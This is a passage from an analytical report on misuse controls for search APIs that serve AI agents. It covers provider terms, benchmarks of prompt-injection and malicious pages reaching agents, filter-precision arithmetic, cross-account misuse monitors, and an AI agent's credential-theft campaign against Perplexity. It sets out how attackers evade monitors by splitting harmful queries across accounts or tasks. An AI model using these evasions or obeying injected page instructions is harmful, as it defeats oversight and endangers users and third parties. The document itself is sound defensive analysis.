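Brave can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believes that their use is about to cause material damage to someone's systems or creates serious legal exposure for Brave. An agent caught looking for servers to attack might meet that test. For any other suspected breach of its list of forbidden uses, Brave gives the customer notice and five days to fix the problem. Someone looking for a way to make a toxin could easily finish in that time. Microsoft has more discretion and may suspend a customer at once, with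 or without notice. It may also close the account of anyone it has suspended more than twice in a year.

Providers do little to check who their customers are. According to Brave's *Privacy Notice*, the company asked even people on its free plan for payment details, to guard against misuse. When customers pay in cryptocurrency, Brave uses their wallet address to screen for abuse. Either check can help Brave keep out a banned customer who returns with the same card or wallet, but Brave can't learn from them what a new customer intends to do.

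| Control | What it acts on | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Brave: adult-content setting | Results | On, at "moderate" |
| Brave: removal of unlawful content | Results | Always on |
| Older Bing API: adult-content setting | Results | On, at "moderate" |
| Google Agent Search: SafeSearch | Results | Customer switches it on or off |
| Google Agent Search: summary filter | Request and summary | Always on |
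| Exa: moderation | Results | Off |
| Brave, Microsoft, Tavily, You.com: forbidden uses | Customer | Part of the contract |
| Brave: payment and wallet checks | Customer | Part of signing up or paying |

None of these companies appears to publish how many API customers it has suspended for harmful searches, or how many results its filters remove. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any customer has ever been suspended for breaking a rule against researching weapons. Brave also forbids customers to use its search results to evaluate or benchmark AI models. On a strict reading, that could stop researchers from using its API for experiments like the one Yu and colleagues ran with live web search.

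### Malicious pages in ordinary searches

The best recent figures on what search APIs let through concern a different problem, the danger that web pages pose to harmless agents. AIR Research Lab published its WebSec Benchmark on 23 November 2026. *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the lab sent eight search APIs 4,719 ordinary queries about fixing errors, installing packages and choosing software libraries. The APIs were Firecrawl, Tavily, Perplexity, Parallel, Exa, Nimble, Brave and You.com.

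The lab checked more than 282,000 search results. The results of 534 searches included content already known to be malicious. The total rises to 1,026 exposures when content the lab considered merely risky is included.

If every query went to all eight APIs, the lab ran 37,752 searches, and about 1.4% of them returned known-malicious content. Rates for individual providers ranged from 0.8% to 2.2%. If each of the 1,026 exposures was a single result, about 0.4% of all results (one in 275) were malicious or risky.

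A rate of 1.4% per search adds up over a long task. If an agent runs ten searches and each has an independent 1.4% chance of returning a known-malicious page, the chance of meeting at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.014)¹⁰ ≈ 13%

The chance would be about 8% at the best provider's rate and about 20% at the worst provider's. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because searches within one task often return the same pages.

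Some of the pages contained prompt injections, which are hidden instructions written for the agent. Others imitated the pages of real software packages under slightly misspelled names. The lab uses the term "web hole" for an attack in which someone buys an abandoned web address that still ranks well in search and fills it with malicious content. One page was designed to rank first in searches about cryptocurrency projects and led to a program that the lab linked to known malware campaigns.

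The lab fetched each page twice, once as an AI agent and once as a browser, because some sites show agents different content. Such a site could also get past a search provider's result filter if the provider checks only the version shown to browsers, which leaves out the instructions meant for agents.

The exact rates deserve caution. Faisal calls the queries real, but the lab wrote them. It started with 8,684 recorded sessions in which coding agents fixed problems in open-source software, chose the 850 with the most searching and wrote 50 plausible searches for each. That would make 42,500 queries, and Faisal doesn't explain why the lab ended up with 4,719. Sessions with a lot of searching may also involve obscure problems, for which good pages are scarce and bad ones rank more easily.

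The lab also has a commercial interest in the result. Its parent company, AIR Security, sells a firewall that checks AI agents' plugins and other add-ons for malicious instructions. The company launched in September 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). The lab hasn't released its queries or its scanner, so nobody else can check which pages it counted as malicious.

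The lab's ranking of the providers is harder to interpret than its exposure rates because Faisal gives no formula for the score. Firecrawl scored highest at 21.59 and You.com lowest at 5.02, with higher scores meaning safer results. Faisal describes this as a fourfold gap in safety, but the highest exposure rate was less than three times the lowest.

None of the 4,719 queries asked for anything harmful, so the benchmark tests whether providers protect innocent agents. A provider could answer every harmful search and still get a perfect score. The benchmark does have some bearing on result filters in general, because pages already identified as malicious should be among the easiest to remove, and all eight APIs still returned some. Faisal's account doesn't show whether the providers had tried to remove such pages and failed, or had hardly tried.

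### What an agent does with a bad page

One developer lost about $2,500 after using code from ChatGPT that exposed the key to his money. ChatGPT had searched for the code and found it on an unreliable page on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Dong and colleagues cite this case in *SAFESEARCH*, which tests how often one bad page misleads an agent.

The researchers used 300 harmless questions. For each one, a language model wrote an unreliable web page, and the researchers added it to the end of the real results from the agent's first search. There were 60 questions for each of five kinds of page: prompt injection, harmful content, advertising, bias and misinformation. Another model then judged whether the agent's answer showed the bad effect the page was designed to produce.

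Results varied widely across the 17 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was misled in 4.6% of tests when it could choose its own searches. GPT-4.1-mini was misled in 90.5% when the software searched for the user's question and gave it the results, and in 57.4% when it ran in a program that splits a question into parts and reviews its findings before answering. Misinformation pages misled agents most often on average, and agents resisted prompt injection better than most other kinds of page.

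Every test included a bad page, so these rates don't measure how often agents fail in everyday use. Dong and colleagues also kept only the questions on which the bad page had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, so a typical bad page would probably mislead agents less often. The tested models date from 2025, and the wide gap between the best and worst suggests that newer ones may do much better.

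A user would have trouble noticing the problem. For agents that chose their own searches, a model rated the answers' helpfulness at an average of 92.2 out of 100 with the bad page present and 91.4 without it.

Dong and colleagues also tried two defences. Adding a reminder about unreliable websites to the agent's instructions did little. Having GPT-4.1-mini check the pages before the agent saw them worked better. This filter caught 44.2% of the bad pages and roughly halved the share of misled answers. The same model was easily misled when it was answering a question, so it seems to judge a page better when that is its only task. This supports checking pages before they reach the agent, which either the search provider or the agent's operator could do. However, most of the pages the filter caught were not well disguised, so it would probably do worse against a careful attacker.

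Filtering also removes some useful information. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that seven commercial AI search engines gave out malicious links even in response to harmless queries. The paper's defence reduced the risk but also cut the information available to the user by about 10.7%.

Many unreliable pages would never appear on a list of malicious sites. Dong and colleagues found that 4.3% of 8,933 top-ranked results came from content farms, which produce shallow articles to attract advertising, or similar sites. In a separate test with 1,000 health questions, turning search on changed the agent's yes-or-no answer 46 times, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. A provider that removed all such pages would have to judge the quality of lawful writing, which is much harder than matching known malware.

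A provider that throttles a harmless agent by mistake could make its answers less safe as well as slower. When the researchers made GPT-4.1-mini use exactly three searches per question, the bad page misled it in 49.9% of tests. With nine searches, the figure fell to 36.7%, presumably because the model found better sources that contradicted the page. Extra searches may help less on the open web, where later searches can also return bad pages, because the researchers added a bad page only to the first search.

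### What the law requires

Britain, the European Union and Australia all regulate search services, and their rules mainly concern what appears in the results. Lawmakers had human searchers in mind, so it is often unclear whether the rules cover an API that only software uses.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires search services to take proportionate steps to minimise the risk of people encountering certain illegal content, including child abuse images, terrorist material and any other illegal content the provider knows about. Ofcom, the regulator, sets out ways to comply in a code of practice. For the largest search engines, these include showing a warning when someone uses search terms that clearly refer to child abuse images, which Google and Microsoft were already doing.

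The Act defines a search engine broadly, as a service that lets a person search more than one website or database, and a company can count as a user. Ofcom stated in 2024 that generative AI tools that search several websites can be search services. A search API with enough British users could well meet the same definition. But the main duty concerns what individuals encounter, and when an agent searches, the results go to a model first. A chatbot company decides which results its users see. However, the Act places the duties on whoever controls the search engine's operations, which may be the company that sells the API.

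The EU's Digital Services Act covers services that let users search, in principle, all websites and that return results "in any format", which could include an API response. The heaviest duties, which include assessing and reducing risks such as the spread of illegal content, apply only to search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated Google Search and Bing in 2023. Providers may leave bots out of their user counts if they can do so without extra tracking, so an API used only by software might never reach the threshold.

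The same Act bars governments from imposing on such services a general duty to monitor the information they handle or to look for signs of illegal activity. A search provider may still choose to examine agents' queries, but the Act would be a poor basis for ordering it to examine them all.

Australia has two industry codes for search engines. The first, in force since March 2024, requires them to take steps to keep child abuse and terrorist material out of their results, including in AI features built into search. The second took effect in December 2025 and aims to protect children from pornography and extreme violence, partly by checking the age of logged-in users. This check would not protect a child using a chatbot that relies on a search API, because the API account usually belongs to the developer or a company.

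A medical textbook's page on a toxin is lawful in all three places, and none of these rules clearly requires a search provider to find out why an agent is searching for it.

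## What a query filter would do at the scale of agent traffic

Public figures on agent search are patchy and measure different things. Ning and colleagues found an average of nearly 26,000 requests per address, but all the requests they studied went to DeepResearchGym, a single service for researchers. Amani and colleagues measured the share of prompts that led to a search, which differed almost sixfold between GPT-5.3-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

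Neither count gives the daily total of a commercial search provider, so the calculations below use an invented provider with 100,000 API accounts, each sending 1,000 queries a day. That makes 100 million queries a day, half of what Google handled in 2004. One such account might belong to a small company whose agents do 100 research tasks a day with ten searches each.

### A day's flags

Ten of the accounts are malicious, and each sends 1,000 queries a day, 100 of them harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful queries a day, or 1 in every 100,000. The provider's filter catches 90% of harmful queries and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

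| | Queries | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99,999,000 | 99,999 | 99,899,001 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 100,899 | 99,899,101 |

Precision is 900 out of 100,899, or about 0.9%. The general formula is:

precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here r is recall, f is the false positive rate and p is the share of all queries that are harmful. With p at 0.00001, r × p is 0.000009, while f × (1 − p) is about 0.001, or 111 times as much. Better recall therefore hardly raises precision. A filter that caught every harmful query would have a precision of only 1%. Halving the false positive rate would nearly double precision, to 1.8%.

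For half of its flags to be right, the filter would need a false positive rate of about 9 in a million. Google's signature for the Santy worm may have done better. At the invented provider, a filter with the signature's 75% match rate and a false positive rate of at most 3 in ten million would flag 750 harmful queries and at most about 30 harmless ones, for a precision of at least 96%. But Google's signature relied on the worm's machine-generated wording.

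Even a false positive rate of 0.1% is optimistic for a filter that reads plain language. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested six classifiers on 1,000 harmful requests about hacking techniques and 750 harmless security questions. At the stricter of two settings, the language model Kimi K3 wrongly flagged one of the 750 harmless questions (0.13%) but caught only 58% of the harmful requests. The classifier that caught the most harmful requests at either setting caught 81% of them, and it wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless questions. The harmless questions came from a test for needless refusals, so everyday queries should cause fewer false positives. But the classifiers read each request in full, while a search provider sees only the few words the agent sends.

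Checking the 100,899 flags by hand, at one minute each, would take about 1,680 hours, or a day's work for 210 people. These reviewers would often have no more information than the filter had.

### Adding up flags by account

The same filter becomes far more useful if the provider counts flags per account, much as SearchAudit looked at everything else a suspicious address had searched for that day. A harmless account that sends 1,000 queries a day would get, on average, 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 false flag. A malicious account would get, on average, 90 flags from its harmful queries and 0.9 from the other 900, or about 91 a day.

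Suppose the provider acts only on accounts with at least ten flags in a day. Suppose also that the filter's mistakes are independent, so that one false flag on an account doesn't make another more likely. The number of flags on a harmless account then roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting rare independent events. With a mean of 1, the chance of ten or more is:

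P(10 or more) = e⁻¹ × (1/10! + 1/11! + 1/12! + …) ≈ 0.00000011

Across 99,990 harmless accounts, that comes to about one wrongly flagged account every three months. All ten malicious accounts would almost certainly exceed the threshold every day. On these assumptions, the filter could identify the attackers almost perfectly, even though 99% of its individual flags are wrong.

A filter's mistakes aren't independent, because it tends to go wrong on particular subjects and customers search for the same subjects day after day. Alfano and colleagues, who work at the AI company Reflection AI, built a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal signals while the model runs. With the same settings, the probe flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions and 5.73% of harmless security requests. A long coding session gives the probe many more chances to make a mistake than a single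 request does, so the difference per request is probably even larger.

Suppose 1,000 of the invented provider's customers are security firms, biology laboratories and similar organizations. The filter wrongly flags 2% of their queries and 0.08% of everyone else's, so the average is still about 0.1%. Each of these 1,000 customers now gets 20 false flags a day on average, and about 995 of them reach the threshold of ten. The accounts that reach it therefore include 995 harmless ones and 10 malicious ones, which brings precision back to 1%. Most of the same harmless customers would reach the threshold again the next day.

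Raising the threshold to 50 would spare nearly all of them and still catch the ten attackers. But a security firm with an error rate of 5.73% would expect 57 flags, and an attacker who cut back to 50 harmful queries a day would expect 46 flags and usually stay below the threshold. The provider could also exempt specialist firms after verifying their identities, though anyone who stole an exempt firm's key would get the exemption too.

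A chatbot company that sends a million queries a day would collect about 1,000 false flags, so the search provider would have to judge its account by the share of queries flagged instead of the number. A single malicious user behind that account would add about 90 flags. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 32 in either direction, so an extra 90 might be noticeable on a quiet day, but a poisoning case in the news could easily add as many.

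### One attacker, many accounts

Now suppose that an attacker spreads 100 harmful queries across 100 accounts, one per account. Each account would receive an average of 0.9 flags from its harmful query and about 1 from its harmless ones, or 1.9 in total, compared with 1 for an innocent account. The table shows how the provider would fare at different thresholds, again assuming that the filter's mistakes are independent.

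| Flags needed in a day | Harmless accounts flagged | Ten accounts with 100 harmful queries each | One attacker's 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 26,400 | All 10 | About 60 |
| 5 | About 370 | All 10 | About 2 |
| 10 | One every three months | All 10 | Almost never any |

No threshold works well against this attacker. The lowest one flags most of the attacker's accounts, but it also flags tens of thousands of innocent ones.

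The attacker does have to open 100 accounts, so a provider that asks for payment details makes the tactic harder. An attacker can also split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. The filter's recall then falls, and even an attacker who uses one account may get few flags.

### Monitors that read requests together

Several research teams have built monitors that judge groups or sequences of requests. Most were designed for companies that run the language model, so the monitors read whole conversations, including the model's answers. A search provider would have only queries and results to work with.

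The design that best fits a search provider compares requests from different accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe how it handles each new request:

1. A language model scores the request for suspicion on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The software turns the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then puts the request in the closest group of earlier requests, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
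3. Each group keeps suspicious requests, whichever account sent them, and drops duplicates.
4. If the new request is suspicious enough, or the highest scores in its group add up to more than a set amount, a language model reads the evidence from the group and decides whether to refuse the request.

The last step is rare, so about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than they would with an ordinary monitor. The researchers tested the design on hacking exercises that one AI model had divided among several agents, each with its own conversation. They mixed these conversations with harmless ones and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it.

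| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reads one conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Compares accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Reads one conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Compares accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Comparing accounts helped, but both monitors caught fewer attacks when there was more harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage of comparing accounts narrows as that traffic grows very large. The invented provider has about 100,000 harmless queries for each harmful one, a far higher ratio than any in the experiment. If its 100 million daily queries made up ten million tasks, a false positive rate of 1.47% would interrupt about 147,000 harmless tasks a day.

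Six people who could see the monitor's scores and groups then spent two months trying to beat it. They found that related requests sometimes landed in different groups, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous requests stayed in the groups too long and caused false positives. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems. They were surprised that the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused versions of the same trick across accounts.

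A search provider already has the text of queries from many accounts, which is what this method needs most. But grouping by meaning would also group together students, nurses and novelists who searched for the same poison. Their suspicion scores would add up even though the people were unconnected, and the language model in the last step would have to work out from a handful of short queries that there was no plot.

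*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes another approach, which tracks what a user has obtained over time, whatever reason the user gave. Experts first list the components of a particular kind of attack. After each session, a language model marks which components the AI's answers supplied, and the marks stay on the user's record permanently. The system flags a user whose record covers a large enough share of any list. Repeated requests and harmless sessions add no new marks, so an attacker can't hide existing marks by padding the record.

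On 336 test scenarios, a detector that judged each session separately had 96.2% precision but only 44.6% recall. Magnet raised recall to 75.0%, and its reported scores imply about 95% precision.

That precision would fall to about 0.2% at the invented provider. If half of the test scenarios were harmless, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. At the same error rate, it would wrongly flag about 3,600 of the provider's 99,990 harmless accounts, while catching seven or eight of the ten malicious ones. Precision would drop because only one in 10,000 of the provider's accounts is malicious, compared with the assumed half of the test scenarios, even though the detector's error rates would be the same.

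A provider could keep a similar record of the kinds of pages it had returned to each account. This would work poorly for a chatbot company, because thousands of unrelated users would share one account and together add to its record until it completed every list. Isak and Dressman also assume that each attacker has only one account, so the method would miss people who use several.

Any system that adds up evidence risks falsely flagging heavy users in particular. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a suspicion score for detecting people who try to copy a model by asking it many questions. With a threshold of 0.5, the score flagged 1.3% of simulated harmless sessions of 50 medical queries each. An account at the invented provider sends the equivalent of 20 such sessions a day. If the errors were independent, the account would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm each day.

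At a threshold of 0.6, none of the simulated heavy users did so. The closest was someone revising for an exam with rapid questions about definitions, whose score stayed at or below 0.57 in 95% of sessions. Real students and doctors probably vary more than simulated ones, so the margin is narrow.

### When the alarm comes

A monitor that recognises harmful tasks may also raise false alarms. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 artificial conversations, including some in which a user had split a harmful task into steps. Most set-ups caught 78% to 96% of these split-task conversations when allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless ones. At the hypothetical provider, a 10% false-alarm rate would interrupt a million tasks a day.

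The researchers also checked whether the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task. Even with the best set-up, it did so in only about half of the harmful conversations. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. On most of the models the researchers tried, monitors that focused on the agent's own actions also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused as soon as it reached the first harmful step.

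A search provider would probably find timing even harder, because it sees the preparatory searches, which are the least conclusive part of the task, and never learns whether the agent later refused.

A filter that waits for more evidence may act too late to stop an attack. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) evaluates an agent's session only after all its tool calls are over, and recommends this for audits and investigations, not for blocking an attack in progress. It also reports that metadata without the content of the calls was not enough, so a provider that looked only at the timing and number of queries would probably detect attacks poorly.

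### How fast an agent can go

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine and sells a search API, reported in December 2026 that an AI agent had spent two weeks trying to steal the company's cloud credentials. The attack did not consist of harmful searches, but it shows that a fast agent can be hard to spot from its speed alone.

Markovic (2026), in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, reports that the attacker began in late October with a handful of disposable accounts and few requests. On 2 November, the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, an average of 62 a second, so the report's figure of "more than 200" a second must be a brief peak. On 3 November, the agent sent roughly 9,300 requests in one 15-minute period and 12,700 in another.

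At the invented provider, which handles nearly 1,160 queries a second, an extra 62 a second would raise traffic by about 5%. Limits on individual senders might also miss these requests, because the attacker rotated through more than 40 accounts and about 290 proxy addresses. If the 48,000 requests were spread evenly, each address sent one every 4.7 seconds. More than half of the gaps within the DeepResearchGym sessions were ten seconds or less, so each address would have looked much like an ordinary agent. Each account would have sent about 1.5 requests a second, which is easier to notice but could also come from a busy chatbot.

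The age of the attacker's accounts and the kind of requests they sent, rather than their speed, may have given the attacker away. Perplexity wrote in its incident report that its own agent platform had flagged "the probing in our application logs". ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026) dates the flag to 2 November, when newly registered accounts began probing APIs and features that fetch outside web pages. But the first fast sweep came on the same day, and neither report mentions an alarm during the slow phase, so the volume of requests may also have helped reveal the attack.

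Perplexity's defences stopped the attack by refusing to fetch forbidden addresses and blocking access to data that the account had no right to see. These checks depend on the action requested, so they work whatever the sender's purpose is. A search provider has no such rule for a query about a toxin, because the query is an ordinary, permitted search.

The agent got further with quieter methods. According to ThreatRoundup, it searched public code and old versions of files for leaked keys. Markovic reports that one of these keys gave it control of a customer's workspace at another company. Security firms run the same kind of search to protect their clients. The details come from the agent's own logs, where its success may be exaggerated.

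Splitting harmful searches across many accounts can avoid the flag threshold. If 40 accounts split 100 harmful searches at the hypothetical provider, each would average about 3.2 flags a day, well below the threshold of ten.

### Slowing queries instead of refusing them

With a precision of 0.9%, the provider affects 111 harmless queries for each harmful one it flags. Refusing all of them makes sense only if:

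B / C > (1 − precision) / precision ≈ 111

B is the harm that the provider prevents by refusing one harmful query, and C is the harm it causes by refusing one harmless query. For a search that could lead to a mass poisoning, B might be large enough to justify 111 lost searches. For most other searches, the provider would struggle to justify that loss, especially since a harmful agent can often reword its query and try again.

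Delaying every flagged query by ten seconds makes C much smaller, because the 111 harmless searches all get answers and take only 18.5 minutes longer in total. B shrinks too, because the harmful query also gets an answer. Throttling is therefore worthwhile mainly where the delay itself is useful.

Limiting how often an account can search is useful against an attacker who needs many results. At one query every 7 seconds, the pace of SearchAudit's suspects, 100 queries take about 12 minutes. If the provider limits the account to one query every five minutes, the same 100 queries take more than eight hours. That gives site owners time to install a fix and the provider time to review the account. Only about 1,005 accounts pass the threshold of ten flags a day, even with the security firms and laboratories included. Spending ten minutes on each account would take 21 people, a tenth of the number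 needed to spend one minute on every flagged query.

An agent that runs for hours and can switch tasks loses little from such a delay. Markovic describes one campaign by the Perplexity attacker in which a single agent created 276 follow-up tasks over 19.5 hours and ran up to 14 at once, so it could have worked on another task whenever a search was slow. The agent also marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends and later went back to 19 of them. The limit would barely affect someone who needs a single page about a poison, and an attacker with 100 accounts could send one query from each without waiting.

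The limit could hurt harmless customers who search heavily more than it hurts the attacker. One query every five minutes is 288 a day, so the limit would in effect refuse 712 of the searches of a laboratory that normally sends 1,000 a day. The laboratory's agents might also give up on slow searches and answer from fewer sources, which made agents easier to mislead in the experiments by Dong and colleagues.

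A gentler scheme would delay each query by one second for every flag the account had received that day. By the end of the day, a typical harmless account would wait about one second per search, and an attacker with 91 flags would wait a minute and a half. The laboratory with 20 false flags would wait 20 seconds, while the attacker with 100 accounts would wait only about two seconds.

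## Limits on automated access to search results

Search companies already refuse automated requests for their results, or charge more for them, mostly to protect revenue and computing capacity. Even so, their experience gives some idea of how many agents a safety control would reach and how many would bypass it.

### Who owns the indexes

Google, Microsoft and Brave each have their own large search index, and other search products depend on them. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises privacy, has relied on Microsoft's Bing. Brave also relied on Bing until 2023, according to heise's *Now AI agents are coming*, which names the AI companies Cohere, Perplexity and Mistral as users of Brave's API. SerpApi, a company with about 42 staff, copies Google's results and sells them. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) lists Nvidia, Uber, Adobe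 and Perplexity among its customers.

| Supplier | Where its results come from | Known users |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own index | The public, approved partners, companies that copy its results |
| Microsoft Bing | Its own index | DuckDuckGo, Copilot Studio, some ChatGPT searches |
| Brave | Its own index | Cohere, Perplexity, Mistral |
| SerpApi | Copied from Google | Nvidia, Uber, Adobe, Perplexity |
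| Exa, Linkup, Ceramic.ai | Their own crawlers, at least in part | Customers of Cloudflare's search service, among others |

Perplexity is listed as a customer of both Brave and SerpApi. A company with two search suppliers can program its software to try the second whenever the first returns an error, so a query that Brave refused might go to SerpApi even if no one intended to evade a filter.

Only some of a search provider's controls work through resellers. If Google removes a page from its index, the page also disappears from SerpApi's results, much as Google's block on the Santy worm protected AOL in 2004. But Google can't throttle one harmful agent among SerpApi's customers, because SerpApi makes all its queries look like they come from ordinary browsers.

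The number of index owners is growing. The European search engines Ecosia and Qwant are building an index together, and the EU is funding another called Open Web Search. The Next Web's *Cloudflare spent a year blocking AI crawlers* describes a pilot in which Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, helps OpenAI index the web. In October, Cloudflare (2026) said the work would help AI products find useful pages and keep up with changes while making fewer wasted requests.

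An agent that already knows which site it wants may not need a web search provider. In November, Cloudflare's *Introducing Search for Agents* (2026) announced a feature that lets site owners allow agents to search their sites directly. The feature doesn't help an agent find an unfamiliar site, but it leaves search providers with fewer searches to examine.

### The end of the Bing Search APIs

On 12 May 2025, Microsoft announced that it would close the Bing Search APIs on 11 August. It said it would shut down every existing instance and take no new customers. According to PPC Land, the closure applied to free users and all paid tiers.

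heise, citing unnamed insiders who spoke to Wired, reports that large customers such as DuckDuckGo would keep their access to Bing's index for the long term, while small developers lost theirs. The index therefore remained available to agents through at least one other search engine, DuckDuckGo, which some agents in the experiments by Yu and colleagues used.

Microsoft directed everyone else to Grounding with Bing Search. The old APIs returned a list of results to any developer who paid for them. The new service passes the results to a model running on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The developer gets the model's answer, links to the sites it cites and a link to the Bing query, but not the raw results.

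That change matters for safety, although Microsoft attributed it to demand for AI products. People running open models on their own machines lost direct access to Bing. For customers who moved to Azure, Microsoft now runs both the agent and the search, so it can check the user's request and the finished answer.

The new service also cost more. The table lists prices from 2025 and 2026, and its last two columns give the total cost for an attacker who needs 100 searches and for a laboratory that makes 1,000 a day for 30 days.

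| Service | Price per 1,000 searches | The attacker pays | The laboratory pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Bing APIs, three of the tiers | $6 to $25 | $0.60 to $2.50 | $180 to $750 |
| Grounding with Bing Search | $35 | $3.50 | $1,050 |
| Brave | $5 or $9 | $0.50 or $0.90 | $150 or $270 |
| SerpApi | About $9 to $25 | $0.90 to $2.50 | $270 to $750 |

Raising the price gives the laboratory good reason to switch but hardly affects the attacker, who could also have used the 2,000 free searches a month that Brave then offered. Microsoft's rate limits would not have hindered a small attacker either. The new service allowed 150 searches a second and a million a day, while the agent that attacked Perplexity averaged 62 requests a second in its first fast sweep.

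Nobody appears to have tracked where the developers went. Brave offered an alternative at a fraction of Microsoft's new price, so many of them could switch. Those with established products had to adapt them to another company's results before the deadline. A malicious operator whom one provider has refused has less work to do, since an agent needs only a new key and a few changed lines of code to search elsewhere.

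### Google's measures against scrapers

Google sells little direct access to its results. Its Custom Search API allows at most 10,000 queries a day, no longer accepts new customers and closes on 1 January 2027. Only approved partners can use its API for searching the full web. Companies that want more usually scrape Google's ordinary search page. Many scrapers send their queries through residential proxies, pools of home internet connections that make one company's traffic look like it comes from thousands of households.

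In January 2025, Google introduced SearchGuard, a system for detecting such programs, which it says took tens of thousands of person-hours to build. The pressure increased in the summer of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks*, gives the account of Ray Grieselhuber, whose company DemandSphere collects Google results to track how websites rank:

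- In early July, American authorities appeared to have worked with Google to seize the proxy network of NetNut. Google put its size at about two million devices. NetNut's parent company disputes the allegations against it.
- In August, Google wrapped the links in its results in redirects, which meant more work for anyone copying them.
- From about 11 September, Google blocked many more automated visits.
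- Google also began returning what DemandSphere calls spurious results, on roughly 11% of the pages the company collects each day.

Schwartz (2026), in *Google More Successful In Blocking Scrapers & Tracking Tools*, dated Google's stronger blocking to around 13 September and thought it affected AI scrapers as well as ranking tools. Rijo (2026), in *Google feeds rank trackers swapped results on 8% of pages, Nozzle finds*, reported that the tracking company Nozzle found swapped results on 8% of the search results pages it collected. On 58.6% of those pages, the website Nozzle was tracking had dropped out of the top ten.

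Swapped results would be an effective way to hinder a harmful agent, but dangerous if used on a harmless one by mistake. An agent that gets an error can switch to another provider, but one that gets a believable list of the wrong pages has no reason to. If Google misjudges a harmless agent, that agent has no reason to switch either, and its user may never learn that anything went wrong. If an agent makes ten scraped searches, and each has an independent 8% chance of returning swapped results, the chance of at least one bad list is about 57%.

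Google may treat agents' queries differently from rank trackers' queries, so the real figure could be much higher or lower. A safety control that worked this way would still be hard to defend, because a wrongly suspected customer could complain only about odd results.

Grieselhuber believes Google wants to stop AI labs from using its results to answer questions as users ask them. Montti (2026), in *Google Is Fighting SERP Tracking. AI Agents May Make It Worse* (a SERP is a search results page), suggests that agents may be giving Google more reason to block automated queries. The explanation is plausible because agents use Google's computers without looking at its ads. But it is an outsider's guess about motive, and Grieselhuber's company loses money when Google blocks scrapers.

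The measures had some effect. Grieselhuber called the weeks after early September the worst in more than 20 years for collecting this data, and many tools were still not working properly a month later, according to *Third-Party Google Rank Tracking Not Fully Working Now* (Schwartz, 2026). But DemandSphere spent July finding ways around the loss of NetNut, and in October about 89% of the pages it managed to collect were apparently genuine. Google still had not shut the scrapers out, even though it has more money and a stronger commercial motive than most safety programmes will ever have.

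If Google succeeds in blocking agents, they will use another search engine, whose index may still include pages that Google has removed.

### The SerpApi case

Google sued SerpApi on 19 December 2025, alleging that SerpApi would use a legitimate-looking request to get through SearchGuard's test once, then share the resulting pass with machines around the world. SerpApi's founder had described the company's method as "creating fake browsers" on many IP addresses. Such a service gets past Google's defences for its customers, so they don't need to know how to do it themselves.

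Google said SerpApi sent hundreds of millions of fake queries a day, which Novaknown calculates is between 1.5% and 6.5% of all Google searches. That volume is hard to reconcile with SerpApi's reported revenue of only "a few million dollars", because 200 million searches a day at its lowest listed price would bring in $1.8 million a day. Perhaps SerpApi needs many requests to deliver one search, or large customers pay far less than the listed price. The scale of scraping is therefore uncertain even in the best-documented case.

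Google's suit against the scraper SerpApi relied on Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the suit on 20 July 2026. According to *Court tosses Google's DMCA suit against scraper SerpApi* (Stan, 2026), she held that plain results such as addresses and short extracts are public facts, not copyrighted works, and Google may not file that claim again.

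Google could still argue that SearchGuard protected material it had licensed from others, such as images in the information boxes beside its results. It had to show that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard, and Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* reports that it had not plausibly done so. In August, Google filed again and named four sources of permission, including a licence from the discussion site Reddit and Google's own privacy policy. The judge rejected all four on 9 November, and the case would end permanently unless Google amended its complaint by 30 November.

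Schwartz (2026) stressed in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge has not ruled that scraping is lawful. She accepted that disguised browsers, rotating addresses and automated CAPTCHA-solving can count as breaking a digital lock, but ruled against Google because of what the lock protected.

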